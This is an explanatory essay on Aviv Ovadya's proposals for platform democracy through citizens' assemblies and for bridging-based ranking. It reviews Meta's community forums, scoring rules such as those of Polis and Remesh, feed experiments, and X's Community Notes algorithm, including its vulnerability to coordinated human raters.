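# Aviv Ovadya on Platform Democracy and Bridging Systems as Checks on Power in the Age of AI

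## Citizens' assemblies for platform rules, 2021–2023

Platform democracy means governing a technology platform through democratic processes instead of leaving its rules to executives or governments. Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation and has been an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposed it in 2021. Ovadya later also proposed bridging systems, which reward content that people on opposing sides value. Ovadya offers both as checks on the power of those who run large technologies.

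In October 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center published Ovadya's *Towards Platform Democracy*, a working paper on who should set the rules for the speech of billions of people on Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. Chief executives, under pressure from governments, decide whether to take political advertising, how to weigh privacy against safety, and what recommendation systems should reward. Ovadya argues that often neither executives nor governments gain anything by serving the public. Politicians want to stay in office, and some governments are authoritarian. Even a well-meaning democracy may have a constitution that forbids it to regulate speech. Ovadya adds that many executives would rather not be responsible for these decisions, since there may be no answer that looks good.

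The companies do have a default for recommendation, engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely each is to draw clicks, comments and shares. Ovadya later proposed bridging as an alternative signal, but the 2021 paper is about who gets to choose the signal.

Platform democracy relies on ordinary people picked by lottery. This method, called sortition, aims to select a group that mirrors the population. It goes back to ancient Athens, and governments have revived it in the citizens' assembly. An assembly brings together forty to several hundred people, pays them for their time, briefs them on one hard question and has them discuss it with trained facilitators until they reach recommendations. Ireland convened one on abortion, South Korea on nuclear power, and France on climate policy after the Yellow Vest protests. The approach assumes that busy people who would vote on instinct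 can judge well when given time with the evidence, which Ovadya (2023) puts at forty hours or more in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*. Ovadya cites supporting research, including a finding that discussion under these conditions does not polarise even groups of like-minded partisans.

### The platform assembly

Ovadya calls an assembly that decides a platform's policy a "platform assembly", and his worked example is political advertising on Facebook in the United States. In the example, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gives a fixed sum to an impartial organisation that runs assemblies professionally, along with a set question about what types of political ads Facebook should allow and with what targeting. Because the company pays at the start, it has little control over the process once it is running.

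Zuckerberg also commits Facebook in advance. It might promise to adopt every recommendation that wins more than, say, 70% of the assembly's vote, unless local law forbids it. It might also, or instead, promise to explain in detail why it refuses any recommendation that wins more than 50%. Only the first promise hands over the decision, because under the second Facebook can still refuse, even if doing so is more awkward.

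The convener then invites politicians, campaign groups, academics and Facebook's own staff to argue for the policies they prefer. It asks every American user, and perhaps non-users whom the ads affect, to sign up to a pool, then draws about 100 members who match the population. They spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and hearing the competing arguments. They then deliberate over at least one more weekend, drafting and amending proposals in small groups and voting on each one. They can also call further witnesses. The hearings are public, but the small-group discussions are private. Ovadya thought the process could take under three months, depending on its scope.

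Ovadya finds fault with each of the simpler alternatives to an assembly. Facebook tried a user referendum in 2009, and hardly anyone voted. Members of an expert board know the subject, but they have careers and reputations at stake, and an assembly hears from experts anyway. Facebook also set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that rules on disputed moderation decisions. Ovadya credits its independence but considers it an elite body, better suited to judging cases than to writing policy.

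Another option is individual settings that let each user turn down divisive content. Few people use them, and those most prone to extremism often seek such content out. A user who turns it off also still lives among neighbours who have not. This last objection seems the hardest to answer, because no improvement to the settings would address it.

### What Twitter and Meta tried

Ovadya worked with Twitter to set up a pilot, which stalled when the company was sold in 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent, got further, and its *Community Forums at Meta* (2026) lists five exercises.

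| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate posts that mislead without making a checkable false claim | 257 | 5 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | 6,488 | 32 |
| October 2023 | Principles for chatbots' dealings with users | 1,545 | 4 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should personalise and interact | 887 | 5 |
| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents | 503 | 2 |

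The climate pilot came closest to Ovadya's model. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on it with Meta, describes three online assemblies that met over three days and voted on whether to inform users, reduce the spread of such posts, ban them, or do nothing. All three put informing users first. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would shrink discussion. Meta said the lessons fed into work such as a tool for attaching trusted climate information to a comment, though it described much of this work as a continuation of existing efforts.

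Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on its later forums, which used the lab's method, Deliberative Polling. Participants fill in a questionnaire, discuss a fixed list of proposals in small groups, question a panel of experts, and fill in the questionnaire again. They rate the proposals but don't write any. Software runs the video discussions, managing the speaking queue and prompting quiet participants to speak.

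The virtual-reality forum was held in 19 languages according to Ovadya and 23 according to Stanford. Its main subject was members-only spaces, where privacy conflicts with protection from abuse. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, support for giving platform owners access to video from these spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for action against creators whose spaces see repeated bullying rose from 57% to 67%, and support for requiring them to take a moderation course rose from 67% to 78%. Only 43% supported the harsher penalty of removing the spaces altogether. In *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance*, written for WIRED, Ovadya (2023) called the process ambitious and noted that Meta had committed to a similar one on generative AI.

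That next forum has the most complete published data. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) compared the participants with a control group of 1,108 people who answered both questionnaires but took no part in the discussions, because views can drift between surveys without any deliberation. Of 144 tests, covering 36 items in four countries, 30 showed a statistically significant effect, compared with about seven expected by chance. Deliberation changed some opinions but had no measurable effect on most items. The largest shift was against chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user. Support fell relative to the control group by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale in Brazil and by 0.6 in the United States.

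Meta names one product change that came from the virtual-reality forum, a form of automatic speech detection called "mute assist" that creators can use in public worlds. The forum also asked about public spaces, but its core question was about private ones, which Meta's example does not involve.

On chatbots, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the participants with shaping user notifications, a neutral default manner and the company's approach to memory. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. The data support this, with 74% to 84% in favour in each country. Support was higher, at 78% to 88%, when users could also see and delete the history, a condition Meta's summary describes only loosely as a preference for "user controls". Meta's account omits another clear result, that 73% to 78% of participants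 in each country wanted chatbots trained to keep to friendly companionship and stay out of romance.

In the 2024 forum, Meta reports, participants again accepted agents that remember earlier conversations, given transparency and user controls.

### Who accepts the invitation

Ovadya faulted referendums for drawing so few people, and critics say much the same of assemblies. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), Paolo Spada of the University of Southampton and Tiago Peixoto of the World Bank examined the OECD's database of bodies chosen by lottery. Among the 343 cases with a usable figure, the median acceptance rate for invitations was 4%.

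These refusals may skew an assembly, because people probably don't refuse at random. Earlier research that Spada and Peixoto cite found that refusers dislike public meetings, feel alienated from politics or expect the exercise to change nothing, and these attitudes may well go with opinions on the question at hand. Organisers can balance an assembly by age, sex and education, but not by traits they never observe. A small group also can't include every combination of the traits they do observe. With five bands each for age, income, education and region, and two sexes, an assembly would need 1,250 seats to include one person of each kind.

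Peixoto and Spada had published an earlier version of this critique on the blog DemocracySpot, and Kyle Redman, who designs assemblies, had answered it. In their subsequent exchange, *How representative is it really?* (2023), Redman mainly argued that an assembly requiring an 80% supermajority can have a large sampling error and still agree with the majority of the population. Ovadya's 70% rule has the same advantage. If 70 members of a truly random hundred vote for a proposal, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so support in the population would still be above 60%.

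Spada and Peixoto object, with good reason, that the calculation treats an assembly as a survey of fixed opinions, when its purpose is to let people change their minds. A different hundred people might have reached a different conclusion after discussion, and only several assemblies working in parallel would reveal this. They also warn that insisting on consensus favors the status quo. On a platform, the status quo is whatever the company has already chosen, so a high threshold protects the company.

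Redman's other remedy is to give people more reason to accept an invitation. One proposed Australian assembly would pay members A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings, and Redman points to Irish acceptance rates above 10% as a sign that people come when they expect to be heard. Acceptance rates across a wider set of assemblies fit this explanation less neatly. Spada and Peixoto give 10% and 7.5% for two Irish assemblies, 3% for one in Belgium, which has also made such bodies permanent, and 44% for one in Georgia, which had practically no experience of them. In the end, Redman claimed only that assemblies are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative".

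Meta's chatbot forum had a higher participation rate than the median, but not high enough to settle whether its participants were representative. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 people from its own opt-in panels, and 9.4% of them took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and point out that the control group held similar views beforehand. But the control group also consisted of people who had said they were interested, so the comparison cannot show how uninterested people differ. Even among interested people, those who took part seem to have held different opinions from those who did not. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items before any discussion began. For instance, participants were a full point more hostile to romantic uses of chatbots.

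Ovadya's design is more exposed than Meta's on this point because it draws members from a pool of volunteers. Ovadya asks organisers to make the pool as comprehensive as they can and to pay for whatever support members need. Still, a political campaign that depends on targeted ads would have good reason to urge its supporters to sign up. Facebook could avoid much of this problem by inviting accounts at random, since it has a complete list of its users. Governments often struggle to find such a list of the people they govern.

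Spada and Peixoto would keep assemblies but defend them on other grounds, including that an organised minority cannot easily dominate a body chosen by lot. That may be the claim that matters for checking concentrated power. A hundred people can be harder to pressure than a board of professionals even if they don't perfectly represent Facebook's users, provided that nobody has rigged the pool they are drawn from.

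### Who asks the question

A company that convenes an assembly also chooses its topic and can ignore its recommendations. Ovadya's prior commitment addresses the second problem. Meta introduced its forums, in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), as "a new method for making decisions", but it describes the results as feedback that informs its products and policies, and it gives no vote share at which a proposal takes effect in its account of the process. These were consultations by the standard of the 2021 paper. Ovadya conceded in 2023 that the 32-country forum was "far from perfect", including in its democratic credentials, but defended it as a valuable first step. He and colleagues later produced the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how much decision-making power an organisation has given up.

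Choosing the topic is the harder problem. In the advertising example, Zuckerberg sets the question. Ovadya suggests that the Oversight Board could identify issues for assemblies instead, and cites Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a small citizens' body sets the agenda and a larger one deliberates on it. Meta chooses the topics for its forums itself, selecting ones that it considers significant, difficult and broad. It also chose the countries for the chatbot forum. None of its five forums covered what the Facebook feed should reward.

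That omission is unsurprising, given Ovadya's argument to executives that an assembly relieves them of decisions that make enemies whatever they choose. Executives have good reason to hand over those decisions. They have less reason to hand over engagement-based ranking, because it holds the attention that the company sells to advertisers, and avoiding blame would not make up for losing control of it.

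Companies do face some pressure to act on what an assembly recommends. Most participants in the climate pilot wanted Meta to use such assemblies again if it acted on their recommendations, and 79% of those in the virtual-reality forum were confident that Meta would take their views seriously. A company that ignored them would lose the public mandate that the assembly was meant to provide. This pressure works only while the company's leaders want that mandate. At Twitter, a change of owner stalled the pilot before any assembly had met.

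## Bridging-based ranking and its critics, from 2022

Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, which the Belfer Center published in May 2022, is about what a feed should reward, a question that Meta's forums left out. Ovadya begins by arguing that because people can turn attention into money, status and power, a company that ranks posts for billions of users influences who succeeds in politics, journalism and entertainment, and what people in those fields choose to produce. In 2012, for example, YouTube changed its main measure of success from views to watch time, which encouraged creators to make longer videos.

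Ovadya argues that ranking by engagement rewards division because people have good evolutionary reasons to notice threats. A claim that some enemy endangers your family holds your attention whether or not it is true. The ranking system then shows the claim to more people, so anyone who wants an audience learns to make similar claims, and careful reporting gets less attention. Ovadya admits that this account is simplified and that researchers disagree about how much recommendation systems add to division.

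Bridging-based ranking would favour content that people on different sides respond well to, including on divisive subjects. Given two articles about immigration, it would promote the one that helps the two sides understand each other, even if the other kept users on the app longer. The aim is for people to understand and trust each other, whether or not they agree.

### Simpler fixes, and who decides

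Many critics of engagement-based ranking would go back to chronological feeds. Ovadya points out that these are also a ranking system, which rewards whoever posts most. YouTube and TikTok also couldn't use them to recommend videos from accounts a user doesn't follow. And WhatsApp, which shows messages chronologically, seems to have had many of the same problems in Kenya, India and Brazil.

Another proposal, middleware, would let users choose an outside company to rank their feeds. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who advocate it, accept that it might divide Americans further, but they think concentrated platform power is the greater danger. Ovadya considers division at least as dangerous in the United States. Middleware gives readers more control over what they see, but politicians will still gain from outrage if enough readers choose feeds that reward it. Ovadya would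 accept middleware if every option gave heavy weight to bridging, much as people may buy any car that meets safety standards.

Ovadya also argues that reducing division is compatible with reducing platform power, because platform democracy could reduce that power. No ranking is neutral, so somebody has to decide what it rewards, and Ovadya, as in 2021, trusts neither companies nor politicians to decide. According to leaked Facebook documents, the company's public policy team commonly vetoed changes that would hurt "politically sensitive actors". A platform assembly could decide instead, and Ovadya accepts that it might reject bridging. Until an assembly decides, Ovadya wants bridging to be the default, arguing that engagement-based ranking is no more justified as a starting point.

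This answer to Fukuyama works only if a company really gives up the decision, which Meta did not do in its forums. A company that adopted bridging by itself would keep all its power over who gets heard, and would gain the power to decide which divisions in society count.

### How to measure bridging

In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, extended the idea beyond social media. They use the term "attention allocator" for anything that selects what reaches people when there is more material than they could take in. Examples include a feed, a facilitator who decides who speaks next in a citizens' assembly, and Polis, a collective response system (software in which many people submit statements and vote on each other's). An algorithmic allocator predicts what would follow from showing each item, weighs those predictions by what its designers want, and picks the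 items with the highest scores. In their account, an allocator is bridging to the extent that its choices increase understanding and trust across divides.

Designers first need a "relation model", a picture of who is divided from whom. It can be a network of who follows whom, or a map that places people close together when they react to things in similar ways. Polis builds its map from votes, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It then reduces the resulting table to two dimensions and sorts participants into two to five groups.

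Designers then need signals, which are numbers for ranking individual items, and metrics, which track whether relations across the whole population are getting better or worse. Some signals come from patterns in how people react:

- **Diverse approval:** people who usually disagree with each other both approve of an item.
- **Response bimodality:** the signal counts against an item if its ratings pile up at the two extremes.
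- **Exposure diversity:** people see items from sources they don't normally come across.

Ovadya and Thorburn doubt the last of these. Several studies have failed to find the filter bubbles it is meant to burst. A 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues also suggested that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. A platform could show its users more diverse sources and consider this a success while relations between them got worse.

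Surveys can also supply signals. Jonathan Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposed using the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each political party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings measures affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other side rather than disagreement with its policies. A platform could ask users for these ratings, link their answers to the posts they had just seen, and promote the kinds of post associated with smaller gaps. Ovadya and Thorburn also take their view of conflict from Stray, who draws on the work of professional mediators and wants ranking to improve conflict rather than remove it.

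A platform can also use software to judge the content itself, for example by detecting contempt or curiosity. Ranking news comments by constructiveness and curiosity made readers see them as more respectful and trustworthy, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

### Counting approval across groups

Diverse approval is the most used of these signals. For example, suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 800 in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and they vote on three posts.

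| Invented post | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Overall approval | Rates multiplied | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| C | 50% | 100% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A has the highest overall approval. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, so B scores 0.36 and A scores 0.09. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate in any group and also ranks B above A. C has 600 approvers, as B does, but they include everyone in group 2 and only half of group 1. Polis would therefore rank C first, while Remesh would rank B first.

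In *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), Blair, de Raaij and colleagues traced this disagreement to two ideas of what bridging is. For a given number of approvers, Remesh's rule gives its highest score when they come from each group in proportion to its size. Polis's rule favours the post with the most pairs of approvers from opposite groups. Post C has 80,000 such pairs (400 × 200) and post B has 57,600 (480 × 120). Both ideas seem reasonable, and choosing between them means deciding how much say a small group should have.

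Blair and colleagues' more serious complaint about both rules is that each depends on a single division of people into groups. They tested Polis's method on the 2007 French presidential election, using ballots on which 2,836 voters could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. Of these voters, 47%, spread across the political spectrum, approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Polis's method ranked him 11th because of how it had sorted the voters into groups.

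Their alternative uses every other statement as a possible dividing line. To score statement *x*, it takes another statement *y*, splits the participants into those who approve of *y* and those who don't, and checks how well *x* does on both sides. It repeats this for every *y* and averages the results. Blair and colleagues prove that a measure must have this form if it meets three conditions:

- The score over two sets of statements combined is the average of the scores over each, weighted by the number of statements.
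- It makes no difference which voter is which.
- Copying every voter the same number of times changes nothing.

That still leaves open how to score a single split. If the designer wants to count connections between opponents, as Polis does, a few further conditions lead to a simple formula:

score of *x* ∝ (1/*n*²) × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*)

Here *n* is the number of participants, the sum covers all pairs *i* and *j* who both approve of *x*, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the share of statements on which they voted differently. A statement scores well when many people approve of it and those people disagree about much else, which is close to what "diverse approval" ordinarily means. For designers who prefer proportional support, Blair and colleagues derive a separate family of measures that includes Remesh's minimum.

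The new measures are also more robust to missing votes. In the median Polis dataset that Blair and colleagues examined, participants had cast only 15.5% of the possible votes. When the researchers hid votes in the French data to imitate how Polis hands out statements, Polis's scoring gave unstable results. With few votes left, its rankings correlated negatively with its rankings from the full data.

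The formula learns where people disagree from the statements they submit, so off-topic statements distort it, and Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to filter them out. It also scores statements one at a time. Someone who needs a short list of opinions for a debate may want the list as a whole to represent the population, but bridging-based methods typically don't guarantee this, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out.

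### Tests on real feeds

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined bridging-based ranking with data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A naive version raised the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links. It could also push down links about controversial topics, since an article on abortion will rarely please both sides as much as a recipe does. Milli and colleagues suggest taking account of the topic, which could mean comparing articles on abortion with each other and not with recipes. Their study used existing data, so it can't show how readers or publishers would respond to a changed feed.

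Other researchers have changed people's feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that reorder posts before they appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X during the American election campaign, and *Science* published the work in 2025. They used a language model to detect eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude in political posts and flagged any post with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts down the feed in one experiment with 727 people and added more of them in another with 529. Both experiments included a control group whose feeds were unchanged.

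After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence interval for the warming effect, 0.15 to 4.06, only just excludes zero, but the similar effect in the opposite direction makes chance a less likely explanation. The experiment tested removing hostility, not promoting posts that both sides like.

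*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. From September 2024 to February 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, on Facebook, Reddit and X together. Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate to about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. On their full index, which also covers friendship across party lines, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small and only just significant in a study with ten main outcomes. They found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

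Two of the rankings individually had significant effects on polarisation. One added news from a politically balanced set of reliable sources (0.044 standard deviations). The other promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity and demoted posts with insults or moral outrage (0.042). A version of the second ranking that promoted posts without demoting any had no significant effect, although it did not differ significantly from the version that did both.

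Diverse approval, in a version that Thorburn helped to design, had no significant effect on polarisation either. The test was indirect because the researchers could not see who approved of what. Instead, they asked a language model to guess how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and they never systematically checked its guesses. Ranking by diverse approval may therefore have failed because the guesses were inaccurate, not because the principle is wrong.

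None of these experiments could test Ovadya's main claim, which is about the incentives of people who make content. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people through a browser extension doesn't change what kind of content benefits a politician or a newspaper. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly for this reason and partly because they could not alter feeds on phones. That seems plausible, but creators might also learn to make content that the new system wrongly ranks as bridging.

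### Dissent, prejudice and cat videos

Austin Clyde, then a research fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, criticised an earlier draft of Ovadya's proposal. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), Clyde agrees that engagement-based ranking harms democracy but doubts that any metric can stand in for understanding. Clyde argues that people leave a citizens' assembly with opinions they have thought through and can endorse, but do not form such opinions by scrolling past posts that an algorithm ranks as bridging. Clyde's greatest worry is that a system optimised for bridging will treat dissent as a fault. Clyde writes that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward", but under such a system climate campaigners might have to soften alarming news to be heard.

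Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism. He responds that researchers should learn to tell constructive from destructive conflict, and that a democratic process should set the system's goals. Ovadya and Thorburn add that bridging does not mean moving everyone to the centre.

The evidence so far gives Clyde some support. Milli and colleagues found that naive bridging can bury controversial topics. The bridging ranker with the clearest effect on polarisation avoids that fault because it doesn't rank posts by whether both sides approve, but it demotes moral outrage. Campaigners often express moral outrage about real injustices, and they could lose reach along with the trolls. Ovadya calls for research on how to tell the two apart, but a platform that adopted bridging today would have to do without it.

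People on opposite sides can also share a prejudice. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 users in the invented example belong to a minority spread evenly across both groups, and everyone else approves of a post attacking that minority. The post gets 95% approval in each group and a Polis score of about 0.90, far above any post in the table. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this and say designers may need extra constraints on what counts as acceptable bridging. Those constraints can't come from diverse approval, so a company or an assembly would have to write them.

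A milder worry is that the system will fill up with bland material. Ovadya and Thorburn mention cat videos, which might win approval from everyone without improving politics. In political discussion, at least, vagueness doesn't seem to help a statement win broad support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements in four Polis datasets with their support across opposing groups, and found either no relationship or a negative one. But people on Polis are already discussing a political question, while a general feed also includes plenty of nonpolitical posts. The diverse approval ranker in Stray's experiment dealt with this by replacing political posts only with other political posts, a simple version of the topic-aware ranking that Milli and colleagues recommend.

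### The cost in engagement

Companies also have to want bridging, and Ovadya gives them several selfish reasons to. Advertisers may prefer a calmer platform, regulators may ease off, and users may stay longer if they enjoy it more. Moderation might also cost less, and Meta was paying a single contractor more than $500 million a year for it. But Ovadya expects resistance from managers whose pay depends on short-term results.

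The experiments suggest that platforms would lose little user time by adopting such rankings. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X. In the larger experiment, the five rankings together cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. Diverse approval was again the exception. It significantly reduced time on X and had no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit.

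Even a small loss may matter to a company whose rivals still rank by engagement. Ovadya and Thorburn expect bridging to be hardest to maintain where platforms compete for attention, and easiest under a monopoly. If they are right, weakening the largest platforms could make bridging harder to maintain.

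## Community Notes as a large-scale test of bridging, 2021–2026

X, a platform that competes for attention, has run a bridging system called Community Notes for years. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Ovadya and Thorburn argued in 2023 that Community Notes had demonstrated the promise of diverse approval at a significant scale. The evidence supports them fairly well on the notes that X shows, but X shows few of the notes people write, and often shows them late.

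### How X chooses a note

Twitter (now X) began piloting Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. American volunteers could write a note on any tweet and rate each other's notes. At first Twitter recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a group could exploit by coordinating its ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues built a bridging algorithm at Twitter to replace this rule and describe it in *Birdwatch* (2022).

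The algorithm tries to predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant captures how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and leniency captures how much a given rater differs from that. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics, so people who like the same notes get similar scores. Left-leaning raters mostly have negative scores and right-leaning raters positive ones. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's viewpoint scores have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain. Twitter showed a note only if this number reached 0.40.

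Suppose ten people rate two notes. Nine of the people have a viewpoint of +1 and one has a viewpoint of −1, and the constant and everyone's leniency are zero.

| Invented note | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Predicted rating from each of the nine | Predicted rating from the one | Average | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.74 | No |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | Yes |

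P has the higher average, but only because nine of the ten raters share its viewpoint. B appears because it would still do well with a different mix of raters. (Nothing in the formula keeps predictions between 0 and 1, which is why one of them is negative.)

The example starts from known scores, but the real algorithm has to estimate them from the ratings alone. It chooses the scores that minimize the error in predicting the ratings plus a penalty for large scores. The penalty is five times heavier on helpfulness, leniency and the constant than on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note therefore earns a high helpfulness score only when raters with different viewpoints approve of it.

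The algorithm then removes some raters and recalculates everything. The 2022 version dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters in the pilot data. By 2025 the basic rule also required a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*), a test Note P would fail too.

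Community Notes places everyone on a single line, rather than sorting people into groups as Polis does, so a note that bridges some other divide gets no credit for it. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second dimension, but it only reduced the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add dimensions as the pool of volunteers grew, but the system still used only one in 2025, according to Truong and colleagues.

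### What a note does once it appears

Twitter tested the algorithm by showing misleading tweets to survey respondents, some with a note and some without. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 users, notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In a second survey, of 15,935 users in April 2022, the reduction from bridging was 26%. The second figure is more reliable because Twitter had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms, and the chosen algorithm's result was probably due partly to luck.

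The surveys also support the central idea of diverse approval. Respondents found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. When the researchers asked whether respondents agreed with a tweet's claim, the notes changed beliefs in both parties, with no significant difference between the parties. But the notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people can accept that a claim is false and still feel that the tweet expresses some larger truth.

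Twitter then ran a randomised experiment on the platform. Users who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet those posts than users who didn't see the notes. Some later studies also found that notes reduce engagement, though Truong and colleagues describe the consensus as weak, especially for the early spread of a post and for posts by influential users.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) instead compared total engagement before and after Twitter expanded the feature. It found no significant drop in retweets or likes on misleading posts that could be attributed to the notes. Engagement fell in parallel on misleading posts and on fact-checked posts that were not misleading.

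Both results can be true if notes arrive late. Suppose a post gets 80% of its reposts before its note appears. A note that cut the remaining reposts by 30% would reduce the total by only 6%, which would be hard to detect among everything else that affects a post's popularity. The roll-out study also gives delay as a plausible explanation. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours for notes published between January 2021 and January 2025, by which time most posts are past their peak.

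Agreement across viewpoints also doesn't guarantee that a note is true. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes need not meet any minimum standard of accuracy. Truong and colleagues cite early research in which volunteer fact-checkers were about as accurate as professionals, but volunteers' general accuracy may differ from the accuracy of the notes that X shows.

### The notes that never appear

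Of the notes people proposed on X up to January 2025, only 8.3% were rated helpful enough to appear. Among posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55% ended up with a visible one. The share of notes rated helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. By mid-2026 it was 10.9% on a dashboard described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, though that dashboard may count notes differently.

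The low share of notes displayed is partly deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues chose a strict threshold because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than withholding a good one. Many proposed notes presumably deserve to be withheld, but the rule also withholds good ones. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. Wojcik and colleagues foresaw this problem for contentious political topics, where few people on either side may be willing to agree. They wrote that, in the extreme case, the system might be good at choosing notes only on trivial subjects, but added that the pilot had produced good notes on politics and health.

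Withholding notes also discourages the people who write them, and authors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. The incentive Ovadya relies on reaches only about one note in ten here, and most authors may conclude that they are wasting their time.

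Thorburn has since given a more modest account of the system than Thorburn and Ovadya gave in 2023. In *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, written for the Catalan peace institute ICIP, Thorburn argues that an algorithm can recognise common ground but can't guarantee there is much to find. On this view, the thoughtfulness of its contributors limits what Community Notes can do about falsehoods. Thorburn expects bridging to work better in communities small enough for members to feel responsible for each other, with time to deliberate and build trust. These conditions resemble those of a citizens' assembly more than those of X.

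### Organised raters

Bridging should make manipulation harder, because the algorithm will treat a group that votes together as a group with a shared viewpoint. Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published code on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note was. When every rater rated every note and opinions were not polarised, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every scenario, even with honest raters.

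The researchers then added raters who marked notes down when they thought them helpful. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, all the published notes were unhelpful. The filter meant to catch such raters worked when they were rare, but it compares each rater with the consensus, so it failed once there were enough of them to shift that consensus. In other simulations, groups making up 5% to 20% of raters coordinated to suppress notes with a particular slant.

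These results come from a model, and 12% of all raters on X would be a very large conspiracy. A campaign against a single note needs far fewer people. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The person who posted the story then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The investigators found at least twenty similar appeals from the same channel and one other.

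The timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked, because notes can lose their status for other reasons. But a note often has only a few dozen ratings, so even a small fraction of those subscribers could matter if they were enrolled as raters.

### Notes written by AI

AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can, which might help notes appear sooner and on more posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI both write notes, that only people rate them, and that the ratings be used to train the AI writers. X has since opened the system to AI writers on these terms. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which X's own AI model, Grok, drafts a note on request and contributors rate it and suggest changes (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*).

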